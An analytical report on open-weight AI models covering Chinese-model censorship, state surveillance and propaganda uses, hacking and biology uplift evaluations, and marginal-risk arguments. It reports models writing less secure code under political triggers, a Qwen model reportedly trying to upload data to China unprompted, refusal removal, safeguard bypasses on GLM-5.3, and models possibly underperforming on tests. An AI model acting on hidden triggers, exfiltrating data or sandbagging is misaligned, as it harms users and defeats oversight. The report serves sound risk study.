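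Naseh and colleagues found almost no censorship in six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. But when they added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, the resulting model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Whether a distilled model is censored seems to depend mainly on whether its training data includes a few such answers.

People who mainly want to ask about Chinese politics can avoid much of this by choosing a model made outside China. In Ozerov's ranking, Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Lightning leans less towards Beijing than Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8 Max. However, MiMo V2.6 Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, leans even less than Nemotron.

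### Could a model do harm without anyone noticing?

Users can at least see when a model refuses to answer. A model that behaves badly only in particular circumstances, such as when the user mentions a certain group, would be more worrying. Nobody can find such behaviour by reading a model's billions of parameters, so testers have to guess what might trigger it. General tests are little help. For example, the model that Naseh and colleagues trained to censor questions about Taiwan did about as well on mathematics and science as one trained without the censored answers.

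Most of the evidence so far concerns computer code. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code when prompts included politically sensitive terms. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, points out that CrowdStrike gave a figure for only one narrow case, an industrial control system in Tibet, where 27% of the code was vulnerable. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to do this. It suspects that training the model to favour the Chinese Communist Party may have had the side effect of making it behave badly in unrelated tasks.

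Booz Allen (2026), a large American government contractor, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and four Chinese models, varying who the user claimed to be. Over more than 2,800 trials, three of the Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code for users who seemed to work for the US government. Qwen3-Coder wrote about 130% more, according to Simis' *What's in America's Code?* (2026). Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that Booz Allen calls this a snapshot from a single experiment, not evidence of backdoors or deliberately inserted vulnerabilities. All four Chinese models also refused some coding tasks on subjects Beijing treats as off limits. Refusal rates ranged from 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro to 80% for MiniMax M2.5, compared with 2% for Claude. Tasks about the Hong Kong democracy movement and Taiwanese independence drew the most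 refusals.

Hirundo's test is the most relevant to activists. The company asked Qwen3-Coder to write the same web service many times, with user accounts and private text storage, and changed only the sentence that named the client. It then attacked the finished apps. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* gives the results:

- When the client was a Hong Kong pro-democracy group, nearly half of the apps let any logged-in user read everyone's private data. For a neutral client, about a third did.
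- Attackers could exploit 70% of the apps for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one.

Hirundo, which sells fixes for such problems, tested one model on one task. It chose the task that had shown the clearest gap among 11, so the gap is probably smaller in general. The company says it can't tell whether anyone put the gap there on purpose. After it modified the model to remove political bias, the gaps it had reported were no longer significant, although one difference between the American contractor and the neutral client remained in other comparisons. This result makes it more plausible that the gap was a side effect of political training than a deliberate trap.

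The Human Rights Foundation teaches activists to build software by describing it to a model, so a leak like this could expose a group's members. Activists can easily leave the group's name out of the prompt. But a third of the neutral client's apps leaked too, so they would still need someone to check the code.

*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test by Cohere, a Canadian company that makes rival models, in which the model reportedly tried to send data to China. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst said that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting", though the result was rare. One innocent explanation is that Qwen learned from code examples that use Alibaba's own storage service and copied an address from them. A single rare result from a competitor is not enough to tell whether that explanation is right.

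Using a local model only to chat carries little risk of this kind, because a file leaves the computer only if an agent or other program runs a command the model writes. Users can block a local agent's network access, but then it can't look anything up or send email.

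## Do open weights help the censor as much as the censored?

Police forces, propagandists and armies can download the same model files as activists, and some have done so. Most of the public evidence comes from China and Russia, and much of it is indirect. It includes military tenders, error messages left on fake news sites, and reports pasted into ChatGPT by a user linked to the police.

### Monitoring and harassing critics

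OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (February 2025) reports that the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, whose users were developing a program to monitor social media. Their sales pitches described a tool that searched X, Telegram and other platforms for calls to join demonstrations about human rights in China, and passed what it found to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI saw the tool's code only because one user asked ChatGPT to debug it. The model that appeared most often in the code was Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, running through Ollama, which the Human Rights Foundation also teaches activists to use. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone ever put the tool into service.

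According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), ChatGPT refused in October 2025 to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

According to the user's reports, one province had 300 people working on such operations, and teams there had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. The reports described using AI to monitor and profile people, translate, and write posts, mostly with locally run open-weight models. OpenAI could not confirm this. Some of the harassment predates these models. The operators claimed to have spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the dissident Jie Lijian, a hoax that circulated in August 2023, more than a year before either model was released.

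Few people saw most of this material. One unit counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them drew over 300 shares or comments. But the user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up altogether, and OpenAI warns against taking those claims lightly.

Closed models did hinder the operators somewhat. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another group of accounts that asked ChatGPT for comments insulting Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks, but someone with a downloaded model could remove such refusals.

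### Censorship and policing inside China

In *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) used procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements to study how the Chinese state uses AI. They work for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, and the Human Rights Foundation paid for the study. They found that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell AI censorship systems to smaller companies that have to censor their own users. These systems can delete a banned post within seconds, but companies still advertise for human reviewers because the software lacks political and cultural judgment.

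The government is also pushing courts to use AI, even to recommend sentences. But these findings cover AI in general, and Tencent does not need public weights to sell a censorship system. Ryan and colleagues argue that publishing weights makes it cheaper for Chinese firms and universities to fine-tune their own censorship or surveillance tools. This is plausible because a police bureau with a small budget can start from a finished model.

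Chinese police are trying out DeepSeek for analysing video, combining case files and writing incident reports, according to *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. Cheung and Lau say most of this is still at the pilot stage and that police mainly use DeepSeek to draft documents. Their support for the last point is weak because the book they cite came out in 2024, before DeepSeek became widely popular.

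Language is an obstacle for the police too. Ryan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan too poorly for monitoring, and companies have little reason to improve them for so few customers. So the state is paying for models in these languages to monitor what people say in them. Tibetans who want a better model for their own use have no comparable budget.

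The police also have far more data for a model to search than activists do. The Human Rights Foundation recounts a *New York Times* investigation of an unsecured police database in China that held nearly 12,000 entries on foreigners, including passport details, financial data and camera footage. A language model could make such a database much easier to search.

### Russian propaganda

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, is the clearest case of a state-backed group benefiting from open weights. John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, helps run it. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts more than 300 new sites in 2025, posing as local newspapers, political parties or fact-checkers. The network uses a language model to rewrite real news articles and publishes them alongside invented scandals about Western and Ukrainian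 politicians.

Recorded Future, a security company, concluded that CopyCop was probably using one of two uncensored versions of Llama 3 8B that anyone could download. *The Washington Post* and the US Treasury reported that Russian military intelligence helped pay for CopyCop's servers. Dougan had complained that Western models were biased against Russia, and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune Llama on.

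The uncensored model made mistakes that a better one might have avoided. Several sites published its confused replies in place of articles, including one reply that mentioned its "knowledge cutoff of January 2023". Recorded Future suspects that removing the refusals made the model worse at following instructions. The network still reaches large audiences, but much of that audience comes from its fake whistleblower videos and friendly influencers. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, 29 had only republished rewritten news.

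### Military work

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a chatbot for gathering and analysing intelligence. The Japan Times (2024) reported that they had built it on an early version of Llama with 13 billion parameters. Meta's licence forbids military use, but Cheung (2024) calls such restrictions "paper tigers" in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*.

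The researchers reported that ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B on military questions, including one about the US Army Research Laboratory, which Vicuna described incorrectly. But Vicuna was also built on Llama and was more than a year old, so the result mostly shows that fine-tuning on military material improves answers to such questions. In a separate simulation, researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to help choose how to jam enemy radar. Cheung reports that this raised the score for successful jamming by about 25% to 31%. Neither result shows that the army used Llama in the field.

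The army has since turned to Chinese models. Cheung and Lau found dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools from a six-month period in 2025, though the army's procurement site posts around 25,000 notices a day. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one request for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen. Tenders also show only what the army wants to buy. Recorded Future (2025) judges that the army is probably using DeepSeek for intelligence work, but relies on a contractor's claim to have supplied it.

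Some of the army's own researchers are doubtful. Cheung and Lau cite specialists at an artillery academy who found R1 too large for small drones and said that another DeepSeek model, V3, sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Others worry that an enemy could study and manipulate a model whose files are public.

### What would these governments have done without open weights?

China would have lost little without open weights. Its companies make DeepSeek and Qwen, and the government could have obtained both even if the companies had never published them. Before DeepSeek's R1 existed, a Chinese state think tank listed more than 50 large models that provincial and local governments had already deployed, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Chinese military researchers also learned from closed American models. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers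 and patents, published in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found them training their own systems on the output of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Llama probably saved ChatBIT's developers time and money, but they had other options.

Russia seems to have gained more. Dougan said there were no very good models for promoting Russian news, and Llama gave the network something to adapt. Open weights could also help the Kremlin block foreign chatbots. The Human Rights Foundation notes that the Russian proposal to block them would still allow Qwen or DeepSeek on computers that Russian state bodies and companies control. Hobbs and Roberts expected a sudden block to drive people to VPNs only if they had no good local substitute. A free, capable Chinese model is such a substitute, and the government would not have had to pay to train it.

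There is little evidence on whether open weights help poorer governments censor. Governments that do not build their own surveillance systems can buy finished ones. The Human Rights Foundation, citing an investigation by VSquare and Citizen Lab, reports that Hungary under Viktor Orbán bought tools that tracked people's phones and online activity. China also exports surveillance systems, and a lecturer in Nigeria recently urged the government there to adopt the Chinese approach. None of these examples depends on open weights.

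An open-weight model could save a poor government a lot of labour. If a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, running on one graphics card, could sort five social media posts a second, it would sort 432,000 a day, as many as 150 people could read in eight-hour shifts at ten seconds a post. The model will make mistakes, especially in languages such as Burmese, but police can tolerate errors that an activist cannot, because a false alarm takes the police a few minutes, while the person they wrongly question may lose much more.

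A local model gives governments the same privacy it gives dissidents. OpenAI caught several of these operations by reading what their operators typed into ChatGPT, but it could not read what they typed into a model they ran themselves.

### China's rules, and why Beijing allows publication

China's rules for AI services set numerical targets for political obedience. Under a national standard issued in 2025, which Ryan and colleagues describe, companies must:

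- drop any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal or undesirable";
- check at least 4,000 items by hand from each body of training data, of which at least 96% must be acceptable;
- keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random 1,000 questions;
- make the model refuse at least 95% of questions on forbidden subjects, but fewer than 5% of harmless ones.

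A companion test set labels "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" a violation of socialist values. The woman planning a march wants to ask something similar, and the label may help explain why Liu and colleagues found Chinese models reluctant to help people mobilise.

Ryan and colleagues say that models must pass political tests before release, while anoni.net found no provision specifically about publishing weights. In practice the effect on downloads varies, as the contrast between R1 and QwQ showed. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) cites research by Alex Colville of the China Media Project that seems to show censorship in Chinese models getting stricter.

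Beijing could still order companies to stop publishing model weights, but it has not. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, concludes that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable, because they let companies publish DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both more open source and "security and controllability", so Webster thinks the government has not settled how to balance the two.

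Many observers expect Beijing to stop open releases once they help dissidents. Webster doubts this, because officials have other controls:

- People must verify their identity to get online and to use the platforms that reach large audiences.
- The authorities monitor those platforms.
- Published models carry some political training in their weights.
- The most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.

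The police could therefore probably trace anyone who used AI to reach or mobilise large numbers of people. Webster adds that if discontent were so widespread that targeted repression failed, the Party would be in danger with or without AI. A serious cyberattack or a demonstration that AI can help make a pathogen seems to Webster more likely to change Beijing's mind.

The last two controls are weak. Interpretic's modified Qwen3.8 27B answers most of the questions the original model censors, and it runs on a home computer. A person writing leaflets or planning a march does not need Kimi K3. Webster's argument therefore depends mainly on identity checks and monitoring, for which there is much better evidence.

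China's treatment of Bitchat, a messaging app that works over Bluetooth without the internet, supports Webster's view. Jack Dorsey built the app in a weekend with AI writing the code. It has since disappeared from Apple's Chinese app store, and officials say it broke rules on services that can mobilise the public, according to the Human Rights Foundation. China has acted against an app that lets people contact one another, while allowing companies to publish models, which mostly don't let people do that.

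Webster's account is an inference from what Beijing has not done, informed by conversations with Chinese and foreign experts. Officials may simply value the business benefits, since open releases have won Chinese companies customers, investors and goodwill abroad. A company can also stop publishing its models for commercial reasons, without a government order. Alibaba kept its strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed, then resumed publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8.

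### What Webster and Gladstein would have to show

Gladstein claims activists with AI assistants can do far more work, and the Human Rights Foundation expects such tools to help them "move faster than the regimes trying to silence them". Webster considers only whether dissidents could threaten Party rule in China. Both could be right, since a Venezuelan exile can build a website in a day and publish it safely from abroad, while someone in Beijing with the same laptop would have to post under a verified identity.

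They disagree more directly about what holds activists back. An assistant helps a great deal if activists lack programmers, translators and time, but much less if their main difficulty is reaching people without getting caught. A Russian operation that used ChatGPT gives some evidence on reach. OpenAI traced six of its posts on X to a single prompt. One had more than 150,000 views and another had 57. The first account had over 600,000 followers and the second had 827, so the audience depended much more on who posted than on how the text was written. But activists searching thousands of documents for corrupt payments don't need an audience until they finish.

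Gladstein would need to compare activists who got an assistant with similar activists who did not. If more people apply for an Agent Camp than it can take, the foundation could draw lots, as Chen and Yang did in Beijing. Six months later, it could count what each group had produced and how many people had used it. To show that open weights in particular help, the study would need some activists to use a closed chatbot instead. It would also have to record whether the authorities had blocked, hacked or arrested any of the activists.

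Webster would need evidence that China's other controls catch people who organise with a local model, such as court cases in which police traced them through their accounts. A group that used such a model to build a large following inside China and stayed anonymous would be strong evidence against the argument. The lack of known cases proves little, because few people may have tried and anyone who succeeded would have reason to keep quiet. Beijing's decisions may be easier to observe. If it banned open releases after a wave of protests, with no cyberattack or other disaster to explain the ban, its officials were probably less confident than Webster believes.

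## How much dangerous help does publishing a model add?

Criminals can use open-weight models too, but hackers had tools long before language models, and libraries and the web already contain many dangerous facts. Therefore, only the harm that would not have happened without a new release, called its marginal risk, should count against it.

### Added to what?

Releasing a model can add harm by leading more people to attempt something harmful or by helping more of them succeed. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some crime with existing tools and 2% succeed, for 20 successful crimes. If a new model's release raises this to 1,500 attempts and a 3% success rate, there are 45. The marginal risk of the release is the extra 25 successful crimes a year.

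Nobody can observe these numbers directly, so researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they already had. Most uplift studies compare a model with internet search. That comparison shows whether AI helps at all, but a company deciding whether to publish a model also needs to know how much more it helps than the models people can already use.

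*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that comparison and says most current evaluations do not make it systematically. It would base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed ones. A model beyond them would need the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release, while a model well below them would need only light measures. A problem with this yardstick is that closed models come with refusals, monitoring and account bans, so a thief may get more use out of a downloaded model that is six months behind than out of a better closed one that blocks the request.

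### Hacking: four to seven months behind

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023, and the best models have consistently been closed. In July 2026 it published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

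Part of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The easiest are suited to someone like a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest usually require a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

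The institute also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step without human help. On its main range, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new. UK AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from its short tasks because it has fewer ranges. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

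The American testing centre CAISI came to a similar view in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which rates the model's hacking ability as comparable to that of Opus 4.6.

Open models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on tasks that both always solved. On the same basis, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A gang attacking thousands of small businesses may care more about paying roughly a forty-fifth of the price than about having the latest model.

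UK AISI sees the gap between the best closed models and open-weight models as time to prepare. Defenders with access to those closed models have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download an equally capable model.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 arrived in July, too late for that study, with its weights due by the 27th. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on the same main range, The Last Ones. This simulated attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of its ten runs, while the best closed models finished in six or seven out of ten. No model had finished it until Claude Mythos Preview did in April.

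The two institutes also asked Kimi K3 to develop attacks from 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. It scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code they like on the target. The best closed models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of these attacks. Real attacks would be harder because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a way through. The model also started with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone has given it access. They had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the scores compare what the models can do rather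 than what a customer could get them to do.

### GLM-5.3 and the Firefox experiment

Z.ai had a stronger model within weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the company held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai said it would use the time to test and strengthen its controls.

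In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The security firm Irregular found that it could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the firm's best result for an open model, though behind the leading closed ones. Japan's AI Safety Institute judged GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

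Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails the closed models differ. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post from Anthropic, liken it to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was only about four months older. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it six to seven months behind, using a hacking index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Both may be right, because Anthropic looked only at the ability to build a working attack from start to finish without help, while Epoch's index is broader. Open models seem to lag more at hacking than in general, where Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

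Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested what an unsophisticated hacker could do with GLM-5.3. When Mozilla repairs a security flaw in its Firefox browser, it publishes the repaired code before the update reaches users. Hackers can study the repair to find the flaw and attack people who don't have the update yet. GLM-5.3 produced a working attack for each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It built a web page that could read files from the computer of anyone who opened it. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most two days.

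A real beginner would have had to spend more than $1,000. The researchers spent over $100,000 in total, much of it on a realistic test environment and early trials. A similar sum spent on Chrome produced no successful attack. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, undisclosed flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Even so, the experiment shows that a model anyone can download can do work that used to take a skilled person a long time. No company hosting GLM-5.3 refused or stepped in, but the researchers had described the task as a security exercise.

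Fasano and colleagues found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same tricks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which sells Claude, benefits from this comparison, but the Firefox experiment and the government tests of Kimi K3 also found little resistance from Chinese open models.

What GLM-5.3 adds for an attacker depends on what they would otherwise have used:

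| Without GLM-5.3, the attacker would use | With GLM-5.3, the attacker gets |
|---|---|
| The previous GLM model | More than twice the ability to develop attack code, by the Japanese institute's measure |
| The best closed model, after getting past its safeguards | A weaker model, but one that nobody can monitor or withdraw |
| The best closed model, with its safeguards working | A weaker model that does what the attacker asks |

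Even if a company's open-weight model scores no higher than closed models on tests, releasing it gives attackers extra help unless they can easily get past the closed models' safeguards. Comparing only test scores would miss this added help.

### What attackers have done so far

AI has already carried out much of the work in some real break-ins. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes three cases:

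- In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported a large spying campaign in which AI, its own Claude, did almost all the work.
- In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.
- In August 2026, suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country.

The first two cases involved closed models. Most well-documented misuse of open-weight language models is political, such as CopyCop's fake news sites and the social media monitoring tool that used Llama.

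That record probably understates the misuse of open models. Anthropic could investigate the spying campaign because the hackers were using its service. Z.ai cannot see how people use GLM-5.3 on their own servers, so investigators would have to work out which model an attacker used from traces on the victims' machines. The lack of a known open-weight attack on the scale of the Claude campaign is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

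In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects criminals to benefit most from privately run agents. Saxe argues that no single difficult task holds most of them back, but that an agent could help with many tasks at once, from breaking into a network to staying inside it and spreading. A criminal could manage a team of such agents and check on them occasionally.

Open models also help defenders, as GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face's investigators, and this benefit must be weighed against the added harm. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous abilities, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

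The Firefox experiment supports Papadatos, at least for now. GLM-5.3 could build an attack in less than two days, while Firefox and Chrome send out updates once a week. But software makers can reduce this risk, for example by keeping a fix secret until they are ready to send it to users. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

### Two studies of novices in biology

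The fear about biology is that a model could help an untrained person do laboratory work that normally takes years to learn. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, but not AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

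Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They got safety training but no instructions for the work, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy, and measuring genetic material. The main measure was how many people completed the middle three, which together resemble how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The judges did not know which group had produced each sample.

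Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The models seemed to help with parts of the work. About 69% of the people with models grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps across the last four tasks, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

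The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, while experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few completions, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make novices many times better at laboratory work, but it does not show that they made no difference.

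Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect when people worked only on computers. They gave novices difficult biology questions from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices with models beat the experts.

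Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes without. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience did the longer coding problems, usually one each. The groups were small, and the comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. But the lower end of the plausible range for the effect is 2.63, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

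The studies' results differ mainly because they gave people different tasks. Someone taking a test can copy a model's answer without understanding it, and the models often did better alone than novices did with their help. In the laboratory, a novice had to turn the answer into living cells and clean samples, and could not easily notice a mistake before the experiment failed. The models often suggested the wrong materials or genetic sequences for assembling DNA. Novices with models first requested materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

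Some laboratory skills are also hard to explain in text, such as keeping samples sterile or seeing whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the weeks, participants with access to models came to think the models were less useful, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

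*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds the same split in its review of tests of several generations of models. The models greatly improve people's access to information. Their help is smaller but still substantial for designing something, and low and uncertain for carrying out a whole project. The review also warns that a model may recognise a test and deliberately or accidentally do worse. Models may add more in areas other than biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested one model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions, and found the least uplift in biology and the most worrying uplift in radiological weapons.

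Neither study of novices was designed to measure what publishing a model adds. Hong and colleagues used only closed models, and Zhang and colleagues relied heavily on them. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts open models four to eight months behind closed ones, so by mid-2026 people could probably download models about as good as those in the laboratory trial. The best open models now may help more than the trial suggests, but nobody seems to have repeated the trial with them.

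Almost 90% of participants in the computer study reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards. If closed models in 2025 gave novices this information so easily, an equally capable open model would have added little harm. As closed models' safeguards improve, releasing an open model adds more harm, even if the open model is no more capable.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

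OpenAI faced this decision before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Companies had usually tested whether an open model refused dangerous requests, but that test is of little use once someone has trained the model not to refuse. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore made the model as dangerous as they could and measured how dangerous it had become.

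They imagined an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and it kept its general ability. For biology, they trained it further on relevant questions and on using a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

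They then compared the modified model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. In biology, the modified model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and below it on the others. In tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's R1. On most tests, at least one other open model scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss.

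The extra training hardly helped with hacking. On five simulated networks, no version of gpt-oss completed an attack without hints, and neither did o3.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not substantially add to what people could already do in biology with open models, though it might add a little. This contributed to its decision to publish the model. The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology when it can give novices meaningful help with making known biological threats. A month before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed model newer than o3, as High in biology.

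The method is worth copying for other developers because it tests what an attacker could turn a model into and compares that with the alternatives. The comparison is cautious in one respect, since OpenAI did not give the rival models the same dangerous training. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and test scores leave out things that matter to an attacker, such as running costs. The researchers also say their training data was limited, so a determined attacker might get further.

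*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds the same results less reassuring. It notes that gpt-oss came within about a point of OpenAI's closed model on questions about practical biological knowledge, and that the best models were within five points of human experts. If open and closed models are almost equally good, publishing an open one seems to add little risk, but the model may still be dangerous.

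### A release that is three months ahead

Suppose the best downloadable model on 1 January can break into some badly protected small businesses. Company A then publishes an equally capable model that costs the same and runs on the same hardware. Criminals gain almost nothing, because they could already break into those businesses with the first model.

Company B instead publishes a better model on 1 January. No other company would have openly released one as good until 1 April. If 200 gangs each use it for two extra break-ins a month, the release adds 200 × 2 × 3 = 1,200 break-ins over those three months. From April, the gangs would have had an equally good model anyway, so the release adds no more. In this example, a two-week delay like Z.ai's would prevent about 200 break-ins, and more if defenders used the time well.

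The figures are invented, and a real company would not know when its rivals were going to publish. The harm from releasing a model three months early may also continue after other models catch up. A gang that hacked a hospital in February could still hold its patients' records in April, and someone who learned to make a pathogen would not forget.

### When every release is a small step

Comparing each release with the last one can also hide a large change. Suppose experts agree that a model scoring 100 on some test is too dangerous to publish, and the best open model scores 90. If five companies then publish models that score 92, 94, 96, 98 and 100, each can truthfully say that its model adds only two points to what people could already download, even the company whose model scores 100.

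Marginal risk can mislead even if companies publish at the same time. If three companies have equally good models, each may decide that holding back is pointless because the other two will publish. All three then publish, and each calculates that its release added nothing. If they had all held back, nobody could have downloaded such a model. Marginal risk measures the effect of one company's decision, but it is a poor guide to the rule all companies should follow.

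Open models have become better at attacking simulated networks. In August 2025, no version of gpt-oss could complete an attack on OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 could get to step 11 of 32 on UK AISI's cyber range. In July, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and sometimes finished, and in August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. OpenAI and UK AISI used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement is clear.

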